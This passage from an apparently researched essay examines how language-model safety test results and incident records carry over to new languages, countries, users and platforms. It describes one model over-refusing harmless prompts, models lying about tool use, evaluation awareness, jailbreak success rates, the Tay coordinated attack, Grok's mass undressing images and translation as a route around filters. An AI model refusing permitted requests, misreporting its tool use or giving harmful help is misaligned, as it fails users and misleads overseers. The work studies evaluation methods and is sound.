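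Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report in their abstract that identical prompts lead to different safety judgements in nearly 90% of cases when the language changes. This makes the judgements sound less consistent than they are, because one odd label among a prompt's twelve translations is enough to count as disagreement. All twelve received the same label 12.8% of the time. If each translation independently had an 84% chance of receiving the usual label, all twelve would match only about 12% of the time. The paper's consistency scores for individual models are much higher, at 58% for a small Mistral model and 85% for Grok-3.

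The labels also overlap. Under the instructions for human annotators, an appropriate refusal can count as safe, even though "refusal" is a separate label. Equally harmless answers to two translations could therefore receive different labels.

The results varied widely between models and less between languages. GPT-4o labelled 1% of Grok-3's answers unsafe, 2.6% of Claude Sonnet 4's and 21% of GPT-4o mini's, but nearly half of those from two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5. Hindi and Marathi had more safe answers, while Odia, Kannada and Punjabi had more refusals and ambiguous answers. A gap like this can mean that users get less help rather than more dangerous help. For example, the Mistral model refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi.

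A small gap between languages can be misleading too. Qwen 1.5's share of safe answers varied least, by about four points, because hardly any of its answers were safe in any language.

### Ten countries and newer models

Translated tests carry over the harms that someone thought of in English. Choi and colleagues instead wrote separate prompts for each of ten countries, based on local institutions, laws and platforms. One Korean prompt is about fraud involving *jeonse*, a large deposit that tenants pay instead of monthly rent. Two native speakers per country chose the underlying questions, and each country has 450 prompts, all of them disguised requests for harmful help. The table gives the percentage of prompts that led to any harmful help, including partial or indirect guidance.

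| Model | United States (English) | India (Hindi) | Spain (Spanish) | South Korea (Korean) | UAE (Arabic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 9.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.1 | 35.8 | 48.2 | 38.9 | 26.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 7.1 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 7.1 | 13.8 | 19.6 | 29.1 | 40.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4 | 36.7 | 45.8 | 61.8 | 78.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4 | 48.7 | 50.2 | 45.3 | 63.8 |
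| Mistral Large 3 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 98.9 | 99.1 | 97.8 |
| Average of all ten models tested | 34.5 | 42.2 | 48.3 | 52.8 | 57.0 |

Models' rankings carry over between countries much better than their scores do. The four models with the lowest failure rates on American prompts also have the four lowest on Emirati prompts, but their rates range from 0.4 to 7.1% on the American prompts and from 9.1 to 40.4% on the Emirati ones. A buyer who compared models on American prompts would choose sensibly for the UAE but badly underestimate how often the chosen model fails there.

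Even the models' safety ranking can change from one group to another. Grok 4.20 had the second-lowest success rate of the ten models for prompts in the United States, but nearly half of the Spanish prompts succeeded against it. Zhang and colleagues had found that earlier versions of Grok were least safe in English. The two studies used different versions and different prompts, and either difference could explain the reversal.

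Each country has its own prompts and the Emirati ones may be harder, so these figures don't show that Arabic speakers are at greater risk. Choi and colleagues also can't separate the effect of language from that of country, because they used only one language per country. They plan to compare countries that share a language, such as Spain, Mexico and Argentina.

It is hard to say whether the gap between groups is closing. The newest models in the table date from early 2026, and testers have seldom run the same prompts in several languages on successive generations of a model. Zhang and colleagues did so for some cheaper models and found that the newer ones were not always safer. Among Google's models, a configuration of Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest overall failure rate, 3.5%, and a configuration of the newer Gemini 3 Flash had the highest, 11.8%.

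The answer also depends on how the gap is measured. For the Claude models, it is large as a ratio but small in percentage points, because few attacks succeed against them with any group. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave some help on two of the 450 American prompts and 41 of the 450 Emirati ones, about twenty times as many. For Mistral Large 3, the ratio is almost exactly one, because nearly every attack succeeds with every group. A company needs the ratio if it wants to estimate the failure rate for a new group by multiplying a known one, and making a model safer overall doesn't necessarily reduce that ratio.

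Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models built for particular countries, since such models might be expected to do better there. Some had low failure rates because they gave irrelevant or incoherent replies. CroissantLLM, a French and English model, gave harmful help on only 8.0% of the French prompts but scored close to chance on a general knowledge test. If its developers improved its French, its failure rate might well go up.

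Choi and colleagues also wrote 100 everyday requests per country that contain a locally sensitive detail. In France, for example, chrysanthemums are associated with death, so they make a poor thank-you present. The ten international models identified the problem in 69.5% of the American requests, 38.5% of the Turkish ones and 37.7% of the Indian ones. When the researchers asked short, direct questions about the same matters, the average over all countries rose from 49.9% to 83.2%, so the models often had the knowledge but failed to apply it. Most such mistakes only cause embarrassment, but others concern blasphemy, insults to a monarch or restrictions on photography, and a user who follows the model's advice could face prosecution.

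### Who is asking

The same advice might hurt some users more than others, even when they share a language and a country. Kempermann and colleagues found that their grader gave the same answers lower scores for highly vulnerable users. People with professional experience in health care or finance wrote the user profiles, describing imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client has several problems at once, such as debt, chronic illness and nobody to turn to.

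For users with low vulnerability, the advice scored between 5 and 6 out of 7, so the generic score of 5 was slightly too low. For users with medium vulnerability, financial advice scored about the same as for the generic user, and health advice scored about one point lower. A company whose first customers were healthy people with savings could earn a clean safety record and still give unsafe advice to the people it wants to serve next.

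Kempermann and colleagues found that adding facts about users' circumstances to the prompts did not close the gap. For each topic, they asked ten professionals which facts about a client matter most for safe advice, and asked a hundred ordinary users which facts they would be most likely to mention. About four of the top five facts were the same on both lists, and the results did not differ significantly depending on which list the researchers used. A notice asking users to mention the relevant facts would probably achieve little, if people really do mention what they said they would. The researchers tested single questions, so a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations might do better.

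Age raises the same problem, since a frank answer about alcohol may be fine for an adult and harmful for a child. In 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about subjects such as drugs, dieting and self-injury. They used 20 prepared prompts for each invented teenager, and Education Week (2025) reports that 638 of the 1,200 answers (53%) were harmful. It also reports that 47% of the harmful answers led to a further message that encouraged more harmful behaviour.

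The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations. According to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, ChatGPT typically warned the supposed teenager and then supplied a detailed, personal plan. The same pattern misled the automated grader in the joint exercise. OpenAI replied that it was still refining the chatbot.

The 1,200 answers are weaker evidence than they seem because the researchers got them by repeating a much smaller number of questions. They also don't show whether a good safety record with adults carries over to teenagers. To find out, a tester would have to send the same questions from adult accounts and have reviewers judge whether each answer was safe for the supposed user.

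In a later test, CCDH and the broadcaster CNN compared ten chatbots by asking them for help planning violent attacks, using accounts for two fictional 13-year-olds, one in the United States and one in Ireland. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reported in March 2026 that eight of the ten gave some help across more than 700 answers, and that Perplexity and Meta AI did so almost every time.

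CCDH also used the account of an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin to report harmful answers through OpenAI's form for users in the European Union, and published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. A company that overlooks such reports will have a low detection rate among teenagers, whatever it promises on its form.

### From a test score to an incident rate

A test with selected prompts estimates how often the model fails in a few difficult classes of the weighted sum, but not how often those classes arise, so none of these percentages is an incident rate.

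Claude Opus 4.6 gave some harmful help on 21.1% of the Emirati prompts and 4.0% of the American ones. If one conversation in 100,000 is an attack of this kind in both countries, the model will give such help about 2.1 times per million conversations in the UAE and 0.4 times in the United States. If attacks are ten times rarer in the UAE, the rate there falls to 0.2, making it the safer market. Finding out which case is closer to the truth requires data from real traffic.

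Even the rates within a class may differ from those in real use. Choi and colleagues kept only prompts that had already worked against one of three other models, so the prompts are harder than a random sample of attackers' prompts. But Choi and colleagues, like Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, tested only single answers, whereas attackers can keep trying after a refusal. A harmful answer also may not cause harm, because the user may ignore it or a company filter may block it.

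A perfect score would not establish a very low failure rate either. A model that passed all 450 prompts for a country could still fail on up to 0.67% of such prompts, by the rule of three. The 450 prompts are 150 questions in three versions each, so if a model always passes or fails all three versions together, the upper bound is 2%, or 20,000 failures per million attacks.

The chatbot company can also use a test to estimate how much more often the chatbot fails in one language than in another. It could write 500 prompts about personal crises, have them adapted into Swahili, and ask people who read both languages to judge the answers. Suppose the chatbot fails on 40 prompts in English and 90 in Swahili, a ratio of 2.25. If the same ratio held for serious incidents in ordinary use, the company could use its 979,000 clean everyday conversations in English to bound the rate in Swahili. The English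 bound of about 3 incidents per million conversations would become about 7 per million for everyday conversations in Swahili, far below the 2,700 per million that the record supports without that assumption.

Nearly all of that huge improvement would come from assuming that one ratio applies to both the test and ordinary use. The French results in the joint exercise give reason to doubt this assumption. The same two models were safer in French than in English on one set of prompts and less safe on another, so a ratio from either set would have been wrong for the other. The company could test the assumption by measuring the ratio separately on several kinds of prompt, including ordinary questions where the model makes milder mistakes. If the ratios differ as they did in French, the company should not multiply its English record by any of them.

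## What happens when the platform and the attackers change?

Comparing a model's test results in two languages doesn't show how many people will attack the chatbot in each market, because that also depends on the platform and its audience. The best-known example is Microsoft's Tay, which lasted less than a day on Twitter. Peter Lee, a vice-president of Microsoft Research, gave the company's account in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016).

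By March 2016, Microsoft's chatbot XiaoIce had about 40 million users in China. Lee wrote that this "great" experience made Microsoft wonder whether such a bot would be as captivating in a radically different culture. Tay, built for Americans aged 18 to 24, was its first attempt to find out. Microsoft was asking whether people would enjoy the bot, and XiaoIce's popularity is much better evidence about that than about safety.

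Microsoft gave Tay filters, ran studies with varied groups of users and stress-tested the bot before launching it on 23 March. It chose Twitter so that a very large group of people would talk to Tay. Within 24 hours, some users made what Lee called a "coordinated attack" on a vulnerability in Tay. They got it to deny the Holocaust and call for lynching, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism*. Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets in 16 hours online, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. That is about a hundred a minute, far too many for staff to read before they appeared.

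Lee admitted that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one. Statt notes in *Microsoft apologizes for ‘offensive and hurtful tweets’ from its AI bot* that Lee did not explain the vulnerability in detail, and reports a general belief that users of the message board 4chan were behind the attack. Six days after shutting Tay down, Microsoft accidentally put it back online during a test, and it tweeted about drugs.

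### What differed between China and Twitter

| | XiaoIce in China | Tay in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Chinese | English |
| Platform | Chat apps and the microblog Weibo | Twitter and three chat apps |
| Visibility | Private and group chats, some public posts | Public tweets, some private chats |
| Moderation | Filters, and platform owners who removed the bot | Filters, until Microsoft withdrew the bot |
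| Law | The state censors political content | The law protects most offensive speech |
| Design | Picked replies from a filtered database | Repeated some of what users told it |
| Attackers | Microsoft reported no organised attack | Organised attack within a day |

A new language and country don't seem to be enough to cause such a failure. Microsoft had already launched a Japanese sister bot, Rinna, in July 2015, and later called it a success and said that a fifth of Japan's population had talked to it.

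Public visibility is a more likely cause. *Microsoft Gives Social AI Chatbots Another Go With Zo* (Hernandez, 2016) points out that Tay also ran on Snapchat, GroupMe and Kik, yet the remarks that Bloomberg lists came from Twitter. This comparison holds the country and the bot constant. However, an offensive reply in a private chat would seldom reach a journalist, so such replies may have been detected less often on the chat apps. XiaoIce also had a public account on Weibo without a comparable disaster.

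The design of the two bots may have mattered just as much. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) report in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* that until 2017 the Chinese bot handled ordinary chat by searching a database of human conversations for a suitable reply, rather than composing its own sentences. Its makers had removed entries that were inappropriate or didn't fit its character. They had also designed that character for polite users. They sorted millions of people by whether their conversations contained things like swearing or bullying, found that most of the "desired" users were young women, and made XiaoIce an 18-year-old girl.

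Users can hardly get a new slur out of a bot that only picks from filtered lines, though Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they can still get an offensive "yes" by asking the right question. Lee's post doesn't describe how Tay produced its replies, but Bloomberg reports that it parroted a user's message about building a wall on the Mexican border. If Tay drew on its users' words much more freely than XiaoIce did, XiaoIce's record in China was largely evidence about a different system.

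With seven differences and only one outcome, nobody can work out how much each difference contributed. The case does show that tens of millions of satisfied users in one market don't guarantee even one safe day in another. Lee attributed the failure to both a vulnerability and people who set out to exploit it. XiaoIce may have had equally bad vulnerabilities that too few people looked for.

### How clean was XiaoIce's record?

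XiaoIce had problems long before Tay. Microsoft launched it in May 2014 with 100,000 accounts on WeChat, a chat app owned by the Chinese company Tencent, which deleted almost all of them within days. Tencent accused the bot of collecting users' birthdays, phone numbers and addresses, which Microsoft denied, according to Global Voices' *Meet Xiaobing, the (Fun?* (2014). The South China Morning Post reports that Tencent also published screenshots of the bot answering users with "lewd language". XiaoIce returned about a month later on Weibo.

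Zhou and colleagues describe the launch as an immediate success and omit the removal from their account of it. They measure success by the number of active users and average conversation length, which grew from 5 turns to 23. A company that tracks only these figures can have an excellent record without knowing how often its bot harms people.

In August 2017, Tencent took XiaoIce off another of its apps, QQ. *Uh Oh* (Darrow, 2017) reports that the bot had told a user, "China dream is to go to America". Tencent also removed a second chatbot, BabyQ, which had said that it didn't love the Communist Party. XiaoIce gave its answer less than a year after Microsoft confirmed to Fortune (2016) that it filtered the bot's conversations "on a range of topics".

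QQ, a Chinese app with more than 800 million users, removed the bot for expressing a wish to move to America, which few Americans would call a harmful failure. A change of legal setting can therefore change which answers count as incidents, even if the bot's answers stay the same. The removal came too late for Microsoft to learn from it before Tay, but the screenshots from 2014 had already shown that users could get XiaoIce to say things its makers would not want repeated.

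### What Microsoft changed for Zo

Microsoft introduced Tay's successor, Zo, in December 2016. The company built Zo on the technology behind XiaoIce and Rinna, and promised "strong checks and balances" against exploitation. Zo started on Kik alone, and users had to request an invitation. When Bloomberg asked, Zo refused to discuss Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton, Brexit or Black Lives Matter. Zo later became available on Twitter, but only through private messages, according to Wikipedia's *Zo (bot)*, so a bad answer would no longer appear as a public tweet.

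Zo still told a BuzzFeed reporter that the Quran was violent, in a conversation about healthcare. A filter that checks what users type for forbidden topics can miss a topic that the bot brings up itself. Zo never caused a scandal on Tay's scale before Microsoft closed it in 2019. But Microsoft had changed the platform, how users reached the bot, its visibility and the filters, so we can't tell from the comparison which change helped. Attackers may also have been less interested in Zo because no public audience would see them succeed.

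### Attempts times success

Lee's two-part explanation can be written as a formula:

incidents from misuse = number of attempts × success rate per attempt

A market can have no incidents because attacks fail or because hardly anyone tries. Suppose the chatbot company searches its million old conversations for refused requests and finds 20 serious attempts at misuse, none of them successful. The upper bound on the success rate is about 14%. If people make 50,000 attempts in the new market, the record is compatible with up to about 7,000 successes there.

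The other 999,980 conversations don't lower this bound. If the new market also produces a million conversations, the share of attempts rises from 0.002% to 5%, a scale factor of 2,500. The table shows how much lower the bound would be if more attempts had failed in the old market.

| Attempts in the old record, all unsuccessful | Highest success rate | Successes possible in 50,000 new attempts |
|---|---|---|
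| 20 | 14% | 7,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 50,000 | 0.006% | 3 |

The company therefore needs to count failed attempts, which few incident logs include. It could also hire testers to make more attempts, but 3,000 failed attacks by testers would lower the bound to 0.1% only if real attackers try the same sorts of things. Microsoft had stress-tested Tay, and attackers found something its testers had missed.

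### Why attackers are not a fixed distribution

In the table, each attempt counts as a random draw from an unchanging pool. This assumption is reasonable for ordinary users, who mostly ask what they need to know. But attackers prefer targets that offer money, an audience or the chance to embarrass a famous company. A launch that makes the news can attract them within hours, so the number of attempts in the old market poorly predicts the number in the new one.

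Attackers also learn from failure. An attacker whose first twenty phrasings fail knows to avoid them, so the twenty-first is likely to be better. If attackers copy each other's methods, the company should count methods instead of attempts. Suppose 20,000 attempts in the old market used only five methods. If each method either always works or never works, the record amounts to five trials, and the upper bound on the share of methods that work is 45%. Even this bound is optimistic, because it assumes the next attacker will pick a method at random from the same pool.

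Successful attacks also attract imitators. Suppose each success inspires k further attempts, each of which succeeds with probability s. One success then leads to R = k × s new ones on average. If R is below 1, the chain dies out after an expected total of 1/(1 − R) successes, including the first. If R is above 1, the number of successes tends to grow with every round until the company steps in or attackers lose interest.

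When s is 1% and each success draws 50 imitators, the expected total is 2 successes. With 90 imitators per success, it is 10. With 200, the expected number of successes doubles each round, and the total exceeds 2,000 after ten rounds. In a private chat that nobody shares, k is zero, so the first success leads to no others. The same chatbot, equally hard to fool, could therefore have one incident on a private app and thousands on a public one. In practice, s also rises, because imitators copy a method that has just worked.

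A clean record contains no successful attack, so it provides no evidence about how many people would copy one. Copying also makes incidents arrive in clusters, so the rule of three, which assumes that incidents are independent, fails. Suppose a chain of copying starts in only one year out of twenty and then causes 10,000 incidents. The average is 500 incidents a year, yet 95% of years are clean. A company that applied the rule to millions of conversations from one clean year would badly underestimate its average risk.

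### Records made under attack

A company might reply that attackers have targeted its chatbot for years, or that its bug bounty pays outsiders well to break it. This is much stronger evidence than a clean record alone, because many attempts have been made by people who wanted to succeed.

A clean record against attackers may also carry over to new users better than a record of ordinary use, because attackers look for the weakest point. Most English-speaking customers will never type in Swahili, but an attacker who hears that the filters are weaker in Swahili can use a translation program. If skilled people have spent years looking for any way to get bomb-making instructions, they have probably tried Swahili already. The company can check its logs to find out.

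Attackers who succeed may keep quiet, so the safety record is only as reliable as the company's ability to detect them. A bounty helps by paying them to report their attacks. If a $20,000 reward for a working attack goes unclaimed for a year, the people who knew about the reward probably expected finding an attack to cost them more than $20,000, or had a better use for one they had found. A criminal who could earn ten times as much by using the attack wouldn't be tempted by the reward, nor would someone who would rather make a famous chatbot praise Hitler in public.

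A clean record is also good evidence only if the old attackers wanted the same things as the new ones. Years of failed attempts to extract bomb-making instructions are weak evidence about whether people in the new market could get the chatbot to spread lies about a local politician, which nobody in the old market had a reason to try.

### Grok on X

The chatbot Grok shows how quickly attempts can multiply. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owns the social network X, where the bot has an account. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. On 31 December, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. He also reposted such pictures of other people, including Bill Gates, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*.

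Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted Grok's images for the New York Times in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about fourteen times as many. They estimate that at least 41% of the later images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. Even if every earlier image had been a sexualised image of a woman, the number of such images would have risen almost sixfold.

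Other estimates are similar. CCDH, the campaign group that had tested chatbots with invented teenagers, took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January and classified 65% as sexualised, which implies about three million sexualised images in all, including those of men and children. It found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, which implies about 23,000 in all, or between 19,000 and 28,000 allowing for sampling error. A researcher cited in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day, or some 160,000 a day, while the Times estimate averages 200,000. The counts are based on what the pictures showed, so they include some that people requested of themselves, as Musk apparently did.

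Conger and colleagues report no change to Grok on 31 December that would have made it more compliant, so most of the rise probably came from more people asking. Musk's post advertised the feature and signalled that the platform's owner found such pictures funny. The figures can't separate these two effects. Each public result also showed other users that the request worked. For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

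Grok's users could simply ask, without first having to find a vulnerability as Tay's attackers did. Vergnolle (2026) argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that Grok's makers had removed the safeguards or never built them. She cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If she is right, the success rate per request was already high before December, and there was less trouble earlier mainly because few people had made such requests.

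The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual reports. In one of them, X classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

X restricted image creation on 8 January to users who pay for certain features, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week it barred Grok's account from making pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Users then got pictures of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and Grok's separate app and website still let people make sexual images in private. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still on xAI's platform.

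Governments responded differently. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first to block Grok. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations, although on 19 January Bloomberg Law's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) still described American intervention as limited. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, began deciding in October whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The article also cites a Reuters finding that Grok was still making sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. The European Commission was still investigating in the week in early December when the European Union's ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

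These responses also affect Grok's record in each country. While a block is in force in Indonesia, the number of images made there should fall close to zero, even if Grok doesn't change. If xAI later cited that period as evidence of safety, it would be citing months when hardly anyone in Indonesia could make a request.

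## How well does past traffic forecast failures in new traffic?

A company that tests its model with selected prompts has to guess how often its users will send such prompts. It can avoid this guess by using a random sample of real conversations, where each kind of request appears about as often as people make it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) checked whether OpenAI can use old ChatGPT conversations to predict how often a new model will misbehave. They changed the model and kept roughly the same users, whereas the chatbot company will keep its model and change the users. But they also estimated how much of their error came from changes in the conversations, which is directly relevant to the company's launch.

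### Replaying old conversations

The researchers take a random sample of conversations that people had with the old model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, then grades the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of tools. The share of replies it flags is the forecast. After the release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

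Models have trouble telling replayed conversations from real use. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, but it recognised almost all the material from conventional tests as test material. A model is therefore less likely in a replay than in a conventional test to behave well because it has noticed that it is being tested.

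Because the same grader scores traffic before and after the release, the comparison shows only that the two measured failure rates agree. If the grader misses most failures in Swahili, it will miss them in both periods, and the forecast will look accurate even though the true failure rate is higher.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Williams and colleagues made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April. These final forecasts were not made entirely in advance, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

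### How good the forecasts were

When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next, the simulation usually predicted the direction correctly. Across all 20 categories, it was correct for 84% of these changes. In the nine categories that OpenAI also tests with difficult prompts picked from earlier conversations, the simulation was correct in 12 of 13 cases (92%), while predictions based on those prompts were correct in 7 of 13 (54%).

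Much of the gap between 92% and 54% comes from one category, extremism. Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts were in this category, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test gave no direction. Without extremism, the scores are 9 of 10 and 7 of 10.

Predicting the rate itself is harder. Half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate, but some were far off. The table shows selected examples for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000.

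| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 92 | 110 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecast was 21 times too low for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something.

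The simplest alternative to a simulation is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one did. Williams and colleagues compared the two forecasts using a score, chosen in advance, that measures how surprising the real counts were under each. By that score, the simulation did no better than the old rates. It did better on lies about tools and worse on fabricated facts by almost the same amount, and calculator hacking made its total score slightly worse. An earlier calculation had slightly favoured the simulation, but someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 268.

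Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation forecast more accurately than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. This supports the simulation less than it seems to, because nobody knows before a release which categories will change, and the old rate is bound to do badly in categories picked because they changed. They also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecasts and outcomes (on a logarithmic scale) across all three releases. But common kinds of misbehaviour tend to stay common, so the old rates can correlate strongly with outcomes too. In their figures for GPT-5.4, the old rates and the simulated ones both have a correlation of just under 0.9 with the outcome.

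The method is therefore more useful for warning of large changes than for measuring exact rates. A company would want to know about the tripling of lies about tools before a release, and it could not have learned this from the old rate.

### How much of the error came from changed conversations?

A forecast can fail because people have started having different conversations, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model is used. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after the release. Since these were conversations the model had really had, any remaining gap between the simulated and real rates came from the simulation. They then compared GPT-5.4's replies in GPT-5.2's conversations with its replies in its own. Both sets of replies came from the same model and simulation, so the gap between them came from the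 conversations.

The largest errors came mostly from the simulation, including most of the error for calculator hacking. OpenAI had been running the model through different software from what ChatGPT's users get, and web searches are hard to reproduce weeks later. With a perfect simulation, the largest error in any of the 20 categories would have been about 2.5-fold.

That suggests ordinary changes in a large population's conversations over a couple of months shift failure rates by a modest factor, which is encouraging for using past records to predict future failures. Even so, in the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than it changed between successive models. Some of that weekly variation may come from OpenAI's edits to a model's standing instructions after release.

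The figure of 2.5 is much weaker evidence about a launch among different people, because most of GPT-5.4's users in March had probably used GPT-5.2 in January. Williams and colleagues also left out business customers on the Enterprise plan, developers who use the models through OpenAI's API, conversations with file attachments, and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. They excluded "temporary chats" too, which some people may choose when they have something sensitive to ask.

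The study reports no results by language or country, and a good overall forecast can hide a very bad one for a small group. Suppose 2% of conversations are in Swahili and the model fails ten times as often in them as the forecast implied, while the forecast is exactly right for all other conversations. The overall failure rate would then be only 18% higher than predicted, which would be one of the study's better results.

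OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a replay of its own staff's coding sessions, and warns that the results do not directly measure safety for outside customers, because the two groups use the model differently. In a later replay of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Six days after publishing that card, OpenAI added a note that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

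There is also little further evidence on whether the forecasts come true. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the typical error due to the simulation had fallen to 1.2-fold, so the engineering problem seems solvable. But OpenAI had changed the simulation so much since forecasting GPT-5.5's rates that it could no longer compare those forecasts fairly with the real rates. That apparently left GPT-5.4 as the only release whose outcome-blind forecasts anyone had checked by July 2026.

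### Conversations from other people

The study's closest test of a change of users used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Researchers gathered it by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on a website other than ChatGPT, to people who agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues had three recent models replay 100,000 of these conversations and compared the resulting failure rates with the real rates in ChatGPT.

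Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. This is surprisingly good, given that the WildChat conversations came from different people, on a different website, in a different year, with replies from much weaker models. If the chatbot company could use conversations from another service's Swahili-speaking users to estimate its true failure rate within a factor of two or three, that estimate would be far more useful than a bound that grows 900-fold.

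Some forecasts missed by much more than the average, however. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the experiment to five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within about 11-fold of the real rate. The errors were largest where use had changed most since 2024. For six kinds of misbehaviour tied to tool use or long tasks, which people hardly ever asked of GPT-3.5, errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. That ratio uses raw counts, which can exaggerate the difference when a failure hardly appears in one of the two datasets. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

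WildChat is also less useful for choosing between models. Williams and colleagues used it to predict which of two models would have the lower rate in a given category, and they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The experiment's results are consistent with the weighted sum. Past conversations from a different group of users predict failures reasonably well for classes of use that both groups share, but poorly for classes that were rare in the earlier group. A company can check for missing classes before a launch if it knows what the new users will do. But the accuracy of 2.44 is known only because OpenAI could look up the true rates in its own traffic. A company that replays another group's conversations before entering a market can't check its forecast against true rates until it has entered.

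### Failures too rare to appear in a replay

These studies cover only misbehaviour common enough to count. OpenAI puts the limit of its method at about one failure in 200,000 messages, and replaying a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million.

A model's answers are partly random, so sampling many answers reveals more about each conversation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 plainly harmful requests to five small open models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its single most likely answer to each, but complied at least once with 74% when it answered each request 10,000 times. A request that a model has refused may therefore have a failure probability well above zero, and that probability is informative even if no failure has occurred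 yet.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast failures in far more requests than they test. Let Q(n) be the failure probability of the worst request in n. They found that it often follows the rule

−log Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

where they obtain C and k by fitting a line to the ten riskiest requests in the test. In practice, the exponent of the failure probability shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the worst request in 100 gets a harmful answer once in 10⁶ attempts, and the worst in 1,000 once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. It should then be about 2.7 for the worst request in 10,000 and 1.8 for the worst in 100,000, which would succeed about once in 60 attempts. A test of 1,000 requests with no harmful answer at all could give warning of this.

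Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances, mostly with models from Anthropic. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst among 90,000, their estimate was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. For most of these experiments they calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. Their tests covered at most a thousandfold increase in requests, and a forecast for a popular chatbot would have to cover a much larger one.

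Angell and colleagues found a way to estimate the probability of any harmful answer from fewer answers. They alter the model's internal activity so that it complies more readily, collect answers from this unsafe version, and weight each one by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe version's. With 500 answers they can estimate a failure probability of about one in 10,000. This is importance weighting again, applied to a model's answers instead of a population's requests. It works much better here because the researchers can compute both probabilities exactly, whereas nobody can compute the probability that a person in the new market will type a given sentence. The researchers can also make sure that the unsafe version can produce everything the original can.

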